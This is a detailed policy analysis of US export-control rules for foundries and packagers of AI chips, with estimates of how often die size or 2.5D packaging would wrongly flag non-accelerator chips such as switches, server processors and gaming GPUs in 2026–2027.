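Broadcom's Tomahawk 4 switch chip, for example, is a 7 nm logic chip, so a foundry that exports it must initially presume it is a data-centre AI chip. Broadcom says it has over 31 billion transistors, which is above the 2026 limit. Because the chip has no HBM, its limit will rise to 35 billion in January 2027, and it could then pass.

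Whether it did would depend on the method of counting. The process can evidently fit at least as many transistors per mm² as Nvidia's A100 has. At the low end of the earlier size estimate, the formula would therefore give Tomahawk 4 at least

550 mm² × 65 million ≈ 36 billion transistors

That estimate is over the 2027 limit. If the die is close to the reticle limit, the estimate is at least 56 billion, which would also exceed the 2029 limit. The packager would have to count from the design file to get a result near the 31 billion that Broadcom declares.

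Because Broadcom is an approved designer, it can send the foundry a statement that the chip's score is below the controlled level. A switch easily meets that condition because it does so little arithmetic. In 2026, an identical chip from an unknown company would have needed a licence, or at least a designer with authorized status.

### What the list of approved designers does

The January 2025 list named 33 approved designers. Among them were the makers of most of the products that a die-size or interposer marker would wrongly flag:

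| Product | Approved designers that make it |
|---|---|
| Switch and router chips | Broadcom, Cisco, Marvell, Nvidia |
| Server processors | AMD, Intel, IBM, Nvidia |
| Large FPGAs | AMD |
| Gaming graphics chips | AMD, Intel, Nvidia |
| Large personal-computer processors | Apple, Intel |
| Image sensors | Sony |

Altera isn't on the list by name, but it belonged to Intel at the time. Sony had little need for the exemption for its full-frame sensors because their logic layer uses a 40 nm process, which the rule doesn't cover.

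The list lets BIS set a very low transistor limit without stopping ordinary trade. The agency estimated that the rule would lead to only 375 extra licence applications a year, even though the presumption initially applies to almost every modern processor. Transistor counts alone couldn't distinguish a Tomahawk from an accelerator at that limit, so BIS separates them by deciding whose datasheets a foundry may accept.

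Some companies on the list make accelerators, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Cerebras, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla. If one of them orders an accelerator, it has to declare the chip's high score, and the usual export controls apply. BIS trusts these companies to tell the truth because it has reviewed their compliance records and because they have a lot to lose by lying.

An inspector under an international agreement couldn't use this solution. The agreement would limit the production of the same companies that BIS trusts, and other governments would be unlikely to accept a US company's datasheet or a US agency's list as proof that a wafer held no accelerators. They could use such a list to decide which declarations to check first.

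### Objections from the chip industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for over 99% of US chip revenue, filed comments in March 2025. It has an interest in lighter rules, but several of its points would apply to any inspection scheme that used die area.

The association asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considers unlikely to be useful for training AI. At 5 nm, that many transistors fit on a die of about 72 mm². The paperwork for such chips falls mainly on small designers, since large ones can send a datasheet. But a chip with 10 billion transistors and the H100's ratio of processing performance to transistors would score 2,000 on a die of about 100 mm². That score is high enough for the die's area that 3A090.a would cover the chip if it were for data centres. The association also offered a narrower exemption that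 would leave out chips with HBM or fast links to other dies. This would remove most of the risk of exempting useful AI chips, because a small AI chip without either feature would have trouble getting enough data.

Another request concerned multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. Each design usually yields a few hundred dies. The Semiconductor Industry Association suggested exempting them or, if BIS wanted some control, setting a cap of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each customer. Prototype dies are often small, but if all 600 were just under the current limit at 5 nm, they would contain as much silicon as

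600 × 217 ÷ 814 ≈ 160 H100s

That is ten times the 16 H100s at which monitoring starts in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. An inspector could accept an exemption for prototypes, but would want it limited by total silicon area as well as by number of dies.

The association also wanted an exemption for test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process and gets back after packaging. This seems harmless as long as someone confirms that the foundry gets the chips back.

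Designers add non-working "dummy" transistors so that etching and polishing proceed evenly across the die. The association asked BIS to leave them out of the count. The rule's instructions for counting from the design file cover "both active and passive transistors", which might include dummies. Excluding them could determine whether a chip like Tomahawk 4 falls below the rule's limit. It would make no difference to a company that used the area formula, which assumes that transistors fill the whole die.

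The most serious objection is that when the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it ships the wafers. The package doesn't exist yet, so the OSAT can only attest to the plan for it. An inspector at a fab would have the same problem, because they could measure the die but couldn't verify how many dies will share a package. BIS reduces the risk by requiring an approved OSAT, which would notice if the customer later asked for more dies than planned.

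The association added that only the company that assembles the package can confirm the transistor count, so a company that only tests chips can't. The rule's definition of an OSAT covers assembly, packaging and testing, but a company that has only tested chips may apply for approved status.

### Changes in 2026

Authorized status was meant to be temporary. Under the original rule, designers could use it until 13 April 2026 without applying for approved status. After that date, only designers that had applied would have it, and they would lose it 180 days after applying. In April, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and the agency more time to process applications. A designer that applies on the last day would keep authorized status until late June 2027.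 BIS expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers.

A larger change took effect on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places subject to a licence requirement for advanced AI chips. The same document added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those places because the agency sees a higher risk there that buyers will pass chips on. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and whether it applies depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based.

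According to 이 (2026), in the Korean trade newspaper ETNews article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, foundries and OSATs can no longer use a transistor count to clear chips for these designers and can accept only an attestation from an approved or authorized designer. 이 describes the target as Chinese-funded shell companies in South-East Asia that split a design into chips below the limit and have them made in South Korea or Taiwan. A designer could exploit the same weakness with a 29-billion-transistor accelerator.

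The article also reports concern about the effect on South Korean companies, which make up six of the 24 approved OSATs. Small designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor-count exemptions, so OSATs could lose some of their business.

If a chip's designer is in one of the five added countries, the foundry must now presume that the chip is a data-centre AI chip, whatever its die area, until BIS has approved the designer. This applies even to a chip of 20 mm².

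## What share of large-die and 2.5D-packaged output is not AI accelerators

In 2026, chips other than AI accelerators probably account for 10 to 21% of the wafers that go through CoWoS and similar packaging. Their share of near-reticle dies made on leading-edge processes is harder to estimate and could be from 11 to 38%. They account for at least 75% of all leading-edge wafers, whatever the die size.

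The first two ranges indicate how often an inspector would be wrong to identify a chip as an AI accelerator by its interposer or by its die size, respectively. The third shows that an inspector could learn little from the manufacturing process alone.

### How Epoch AI estimates the accelerators' share

Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's leading-edge wafer output and CoWoS capacity went into accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. To estimate wafer output, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then scales up the result because TSMC has only about 90% of the world's capacity. For the 3 nm process in the last quarter of 2025, this gives

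$8.01 billion ÷ $20,000 ≈ 400,000 TSMC wafers

400,000 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 445,000 wafers worldwide

SemiAnalysis's estimate for TSMC in that quarter was 385,000 wafers, so the method seems reasonable.

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI assumes steady growth between analysts' year-end estimates. The estimates rise from about 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, which gives a total capacity of roughly 645,000 wafers for 2025.

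Epoch AI then works out how many wafers the accelerators needed:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

"Chips per wafer" accounts for accelerators that need several dies, and packaging yield accounts for dies lost in failed packages. The CoWoS calculation is similar but uses the number of packages that fit on a packaging wafer.

Sales figures exclude chips that Nvidia made but hadn't sold. At the end of 2025, Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock. Earlier that year, US export restrictions had left it with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a weaker accelerator designed for China. Epoch AI adds both groups to its estimate.

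### Why Epoch AI's two results differ

Epoch AI estimates in its detailed methodology that the four companies used about 10% of leading-edge wafers and 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025. Its shorter article gives about 12% and over 90%, mostly because the two versions use different months of production.

| | Shorter article | Detailed methodology |
|---|---|---|
| Time from finished logic wafer to sale | 16 weeks | 10 weeks |
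| Leading-edge wafers available | 3.2 to 3.5 million | 3.83 million |
| Accelerators' share of them | About 12% | About 10% |
| CoWoS wafers available | 580,000 to 625,000 | About 645,000 |
| Accelerators' share of them | Over 90% | About 87% |

The shorter article compares accelerators sold in 2025 with wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025. Output was growing quickly, so those months had fewer wafers than the calendar year. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to 2.50 million wafers for 2024 and 3.83 million for 2025. A third of the first and two-thirds of the second give

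(2.50 ÷ 3) + (3.83 × 2 ÷ 3) ≈ 3.38 million wafers

Twelve percent of 3.38 million wafers is about 406,000, and 10% of 3.83 million is about 383,000, so the estimate of how many wafers the accelerators used hardly changed. The detailed version also assumes that 70% of Nvidia's unfinished chips had already reached packaging, compared with half in the shorter article.

The 13% of CoWoS capacity that the four companies didn't use comes to about 84,000 wafers. Not all of it went to non-accelerators. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and several other accelerator designers that the estimate doesn't track. Some capacity was also probably idle. The four companies' share fell from 99% in the first quarter of 2025 to 83% in the second, while TSMC was expanding quickly, and demand for other chips is unlikely to have grown enough in three months to explain the drop.

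Xilinx, AMD's FPGA business, is the only clear non-accelerator customer in Morgan Stanley's 2025 figures, with 10,000 wafers. The non-accelerator share of CoWoS in 2025 was therefore probably between 1.5% and 13%.

### Leading-edge wafers in 2026

Accelerators are taking a larger share of leading-edge wafers in 2026, especially at 3 nm. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecasts that AI will use just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures include server processors and network chips for AI data centres, so the share for accelerators alone is lower. The figures exclude the 5 nm and 2 nm processes.

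A forecast by Morgan Stanley analysts allows a broader estimate. Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain*, list the wafers that each accelerator will need in 2026. The listed products need about 1.07 million wafers on processes from 5 nm to 2 nm. If the world's factories kept producing at the rate Epoch AI estimates for late 2025, the accelerators' share would be

1.07 million ÷ (4 × 1.085 million) ≈ 25%

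The true share is probably lower because output has grown. TSMC raised its 3 nm capacity target to 165,000 wafers a month, or 495,000 a quarter, according to *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026). TSMC made about 400,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

Other chips therefore still take at least three-quarters of leading-edge wafers. By number of dies, accelerators are a much smaller minority. Chiam and colleagues expect phone makers to use 437,000 wafers at 3 nm in 2026. With about 600 phone processors on each wafer, that is

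437,000 × 600 ≈ 262 million dies

before any losses to defects, compared with about 30 million large accelerator dies.

### CoWoS wafers by product in 2026

Chan and colleagues at Morgan Stanley forecast demand for 1.479 million wafers of CoWoS and similar packaging in 2026. They base this on interviews with suppliers in Asia, and the bank does business with some of the companies it covers. Their report is still unusually useful because it lists most of the products that will use the wafers.

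| Use in 2026 | Wafers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified accelerators | 1,174,000 | 79% |
| Nvidia Vera server processor | 90,000 | 6% |
| AMD Venice server processor | 50,000 | 3% |
| Xilinx FPGAs | 10,000 | 1% |
| Nvidia Spectrum switches and Rubin CPX accelerators | 60,000 | 4% |
| Broadcom, beyond Google's accelerators | 65,000 | 4% |
| Other or unidentified | 30,000 | 2% |

Vera, Venice and the FPGAs total 150,000 wafers, or 10%. The last three rows add up to 155,000 wafers that could be for accelerators or for other chips. If none of them were for accelerators, the non-accelerator share would be

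(150,000 + 155,000) ÷ 1,479,000 ≈ 21%

That figure is too high because the Rubin CPX is an accelerator and Broadcom designs accelerators for customers other than Google. The forecast doesn't separate the CPX from Nvidia's Spectrum switches.

The switches in this row probably use true 2.5D packaging. 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？* reports that Nvidia's Spectrum and Quantum switch chips use CoWoS-S. For Quantum, the report is stronger evidence than the ambiguous "interposer" label in Nvidia's package diagram.

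It is also unclear how much of Broadcom's packaging goes into switches. Chan and colleagues give the company 290,000 wafers, including 225,000 for Google's accelerators (TPUs). In January 2026, JPMorgan forecast 230,000 wafers for Broadcom and linked them to TPU demand, according to Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026). The two banks therefore nearly agree on TPUs and differ mostly on the other 60,000 or so wafers. JPMorgan also expects the packaging company Amkor to handle some Broadcom network chips, so at least some of Broadcom's packaging probably goes into switches.

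### Packages and packaging plants

Server processors make up a larger share of finished packages than of packaging wafers because their packages are smaller. Chan and colleagues assume that 23 Veras fit on a wafer, compared with 14 of Nvidia's B300s and 8 Rubins. They expect Nvidia to ship 2.07 million Veras in 2026. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD's EPYC Venice To Outpace NVIDIA's Vera CPUs*, quotes a later Morgan Stanley estimate of about 1.25 million Venices. The accelerators in the forecast total about 16.3 million, so the processors' share of packages is

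(2.07 + 1.25) ÷ (16.3 + 2.07 + 1.25) ≈ 17%

By wafers, the same comparison gives 11%. An inspector who counts packages should therefore expect more false positives than the wafer figures suggest.

Subtracting one Vera for every two Rubins would remove only about half the Veras Nvidia is expected to make, because the 2.08 million Rubins in the forecast need 1.04 million Veras at that ratio. In *Taiwan Computex preview*, Chan, Yen and colleagues consider 1.5 million Veras sold without Rubins a reasonable assumption.

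The error rate also depends heavily on which plant the inspector visits. In Chan and colleagues' forecast, companies other than TSMC handle 275,000 wafers in 2026. These include 50,000 for Venice and 90,000 of the type used for Vera. If Vera accounts for all 90,000, about half of the 2.5D packaging outside TSMC is for server processors:

(50,000 + 90,000) ÷ 275,000 ≈ 51%

The only other identified non-accelerators at TSMC would be the FPGAs, at about 1% of its wafers. JPMorgan forecasts that Vera will start at TSMC and move to ASE or Amkor in late 2026 or early 2027, which would make the difference smaller this year. But DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reported in November that TSMC's CoWoS lines remained full and TSMC was giving priority to accelerators, so server processor orders were moving to ASE, its subsidiary SPIL and Amkor.

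An inspector couldn't simply stay at TSMC to avoid the false positives. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, with 85.8% of them using TSMC's packaging. The rest come to

26 million × 0.142 ≈ 3.7 million accelerators

### How the share could change in 2027

Server processors are likely to take a much larger share of 2.5D packaging in 2027. *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论”，预计2028年AI半导体资本开支继续“超车”，2.5D封装产能再增50%* (金融界, 2026) reports Morgan Stanley's September forecast that total CoWoS demand will rise from 1.394 million wafers in 2026 to 2.509 million in 2027. AMD's Venice server processors would account for 50,000 of those wafers in 2026 and 210,000 in 2027. TSMC is expected to package about 80,000 Venice wafers with CoWoS-L, apparently as part of the 210,000. If so, AMD will use CoWoS-L for much more than a few top models.

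Estimates for Vera vary more. 华尔街见闻 gives a figure of over 100,000 wafers for 2027, alongside shipments of 5.75 million. Those two numbers are hard to reconcile if 100,000 is close to the real total, because each wafer would have to hold 57 processors. At the 23 per wafer in Chan and colleagues' forecast, Vera would need

5.75 million ÷ 23 = 250,000 wafers

This fits better with the rest of Morgan Stanley's forecast. In June, the bank expected Nvidia to use about 1.2 million wafers in 2027, including 910,000 for AI GPUs. That leaves about 290,000 for Vera, switches and anything else.

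| Product | 2026 | 2027, low Vera estimate | 2027, high Vera estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice | 50,000 | 210,000 | 210,000 |
| Vera | 90,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Xilinx FPGAs | 10,000 | 10,000 (assumed) | 10,000 (assumed) |
| Total of these products | 150,000 | 320,000 | 470,000 |
| All CoWoS and similar wafers | 1,479,000 | 2,509,000 | 2,509,000 |
| Share | 10% | 13% | 19% |

The 2026 column uses the May forecast because the September report doesn't include a figure for Vera. Using September's smaller total for 2026 would raise that year's share only to 11%. Leaving Vera out of 2026 but including it in 2027 would lower the 2026 share to 4% and make the increase look far larger than it is.

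The three products are clearly not accelerators, and their combined share was only about 1.5% in 2025, so the increase is a real trend in the forecasts, although switches could add to the share in any of these years. The rise is steeper when measured by number of packages. DIGITIMES forecasts 26 million accelerators. If AMD ships 4.4 million Venices, as Morgan Stanley now expects, and Nvidia ships 5.75 million Veras, these processors would make up about 28% of packages.

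These forecasts have changed a lot within months. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley expected demand for 1 million CoWoS wafers in 2026, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). By May 2026, it expected almost 50% more. For 2027, 快科技's *台积电订单排名出炉* (2026) reported a June forecast of 2.694 million wafers, which the bank had cut by 7% by September. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* gives an earlier estimate of 270,000 wafers for Venice, compared with 210,000.

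Idle capacity is less of a problem for Morgan Stanley's forecast than for Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, because Morgan Stanley forecasts what customers will use, while Epoch AI divides by what TSMC could have packaged. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) also reports that CoWoS was still in short supply in September, so large amounts of unused capacity are unlikely.

### Intel's bridge packaging

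The CoWoS totals leave out EMIB, the silicon bridges in Intel's server processors, so non-accelerator chips could make up a much larger share of all 2.5D packaging than of CoWoS.

According to the September forecast, Intel has capacity for 110,000 wafers a month of EMIB-M, the main current version of EMIB. That is 1.32 million wafers a year, almost as much as the world's annual CoWoS demand. Amazon's Trainium3 and Trainium4 accelerators and Intel's server processors use EMIB-M.

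The two totals may not be directly comparable. Morgan Stanley explicitly converts the newer EMIB-T into CoWoS equivalents, but it isn't clear that the EMIB-M figure uses the same unit. If it does, and Intel's processors use half the capacity, the non-accelerator share in 2026 would be at least

(150,000 + 660,000) ÷ (1,479,000 + 1,320,000) ≈ 29%

The figure of one half is only an illustration. A count of Intel's packages would improve the estimate more than another TSMC forecast would. Including Intel's laptop processors on silicon bases and Apple's largest Mac chips would raise the non-AI share further.

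### From wafers to near-reticle dies

Neither Epoch AI nor Morgan Stanley estimates what share of near-reticle dies are accelerators. Their figures for all leading-edge wafers can't be used to estimate this share, because most of those wafers hold small dies. The alternative is to multiply each product's shipments by the number of large dies it contains.

The number of dies on a wafer follows from the formula introduced earlier. For an 800 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer, it gives

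N ≈ π(150)² ÷ 800 − π(300) ÷ √(2 × 800)

N ≈ 88.4 − 23.6 ≈ 64

Epoch AI also excludes a 3 mm ring around the edge of the wafer, where dies aren't usable. This reduces the usable diameter to 294 mm and the result to about 61.

Far fewer dies end up in finished accelerators. Chan and colleagues expect Nvidia to make 5.46 million B300s from 433,000 wafers. Each has two dies, so a wafer supplies

(2 × 5.46 million) ÷ 433,000 ≈ 25 dies

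About 60 dies of the assumed 850 mm² would fit on each wafer, so fewer than half are used. Epoch AI assumes a higher share, with 50 to 85% of dies usable on advanced processes. In either case, an inspector who counted every printed die would overestimate the number of accelerators. The inspector would also need the wafer test results or a second count at the packaging plant.

The estimate below counts dies in finished products. This makes little difference to the non-accelerator share if yields are similar across large dies.

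| Accelerator | Packages in 2026 (millions) | Near-reticle dies in each | Dies (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 5.46 | 2 | 10.92 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2.08 | 2 | 4.16 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2.03 | 1 | 2.03 |
| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | 2.32 | 2 | 4.64 |
| Google TPU v8, both versions | 1.76 | 2 | 3.52 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 1.70 | 2 | 3.40 |
| Microsoft Maia | 0.17 | 1 | 0.17 |
| AMD MI400 series | 0.65 | 2 | 1.30 |
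| Total | 16.17 | | 30.14 |

The shipment figures come from Chan and colleagues, who assume that the Ironwood and Trainium3 dies measure 700 mm², although neither chip's maker has published a size. If the dies were actually smaller than 600 mm², the total would fall by 8 million dies. The AMD row counts the two base dies under the compute dies. Chiam and colleagues report that the base dies use a 3 nm process, so a marker restricted to leading-edge wafers would still include them.

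The table leaves out Meta's accelerators, Chinese designs and smaller companies' designs. Including any that have near-reticle dies on leading-edge processes would reduce the non-accelerator share.

### Large dies in other products

Vera adds 2.07 million near-reticle dies, one per processor. NVLink switches can be estimated from the number of accelerators. Nvidia's standard racks have one switch for every four B300s and one for every two Rubins. If all these accelerators were in such racks, the number of switches would be

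(5.46 million ÷ 4) + (2.08 million ÷ 2) ≈ 2.4 million

The low case is 0.7 million, which assumes that only half of the B300s are in these racks and that the Rubin generation's switch die is smaller than 600 mm².

The low case for Ethernet switches is zero, because Broadcom's newest dies may all be below the threshold. The high case assumes that they all exceed it and that every accelerator is in a Tomahawk 5 network with 800 Gb/s per accelerator. Such a network needs 7.8 switches per hundred accelerators, or 1.3 million switches in total.

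Nvidia doesn't report how many GB202 gaming dies it sells. The world's factories made about 2.4 million wafers of the 5 nm class in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. If the GB202 gets between 1% and 5% of that amount and 60% of its dies are usable, the range is

24,000 × 70 × 0.6 ≈ 1 million dies

120,000 × 70 × 0.6 ≈ 5 million dies

The 1% and 5% are assumptions. At 5%, the GB202 would use more than a quarter as many wafers as the B300, which is a lot for a die sold only in expensive cards.

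Intel's Xeon 6 with high-performance cores has compute dies of about 600 mm², so close to the threshold that they may not count as large. If they do, and Intel ships 1.5 million of these processors with an average of two compute dies each, they add 3 million large dies. The shipment figure is also an assumption.

Large FPGAs account for little of this output. About 15 packages the size of AMD's VP1902 fit on a packaging wafer, so even if Xilinx used all of its 10,000 packaging wafers for that chip, it would make only 150,000 chips. The VP1902's dies are also made on a process too old to meet a leading-edge marker. IBM's mainframe processors sell in small numbers.

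### Low and high estimates for near-reticle dies

The low case combines the assumptions that produce the smallest non-accelerator share, and the high case combines those that produce the largest. Both cover only leading-edge dies of at least 600 mm².

| Millions of dies in 2026 | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 30.1 | 22.1 |
| Nvidia Vera | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| NVLink switches | 0.7 | 2.4 |
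| Ethernet switches | 0 | 1.3 |
| GB202 gaming and professional cards | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Xeon 6 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 33.9 | 35.9 |
| Not accelerators | 11% | 38% |
| Neither accelerators nor AI-cluster support chips | 3% | 22% |

In the last row, Vera and both kinds of switches count as part of an AI data centre rather than as false positives. These chips make up nearly three-quarters of the false positives in the low case, so the choice of definition matters more than the remaining false positives. In the high case, most are gaming and server dies.

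It is unlikely that every assumption would be wrong in the same direction, so the real share is probably well inside the range. Starting from the low case and changing one input at a time shows which matters most:

| Input changed to its high-case value | Share that is not accelerators |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| GB202 shipments | 21% |
| Xeon 6 die size | 18% |
| NVLink switches | 15% |
| Ironwood and Trainium3 die sizes | 15% |
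| Ethernet switches | 14% |

The number of GB202 dies produced has the largest effect on the non-AI share. Nvidia could settle that number by disclosing one production figure, though an inspector would want to check it against TSMC's wafer records. The size of the Xeon die is easier to establish, because anyone with an opened sample could measure it.

Including chips that aren't made on leading-edge processes would raise the range, because it would add full-frame camera sensors, Intel's Emerald Rapids server processors and perhaps Broadcom's Tomahawk 4, but few current accelerators.
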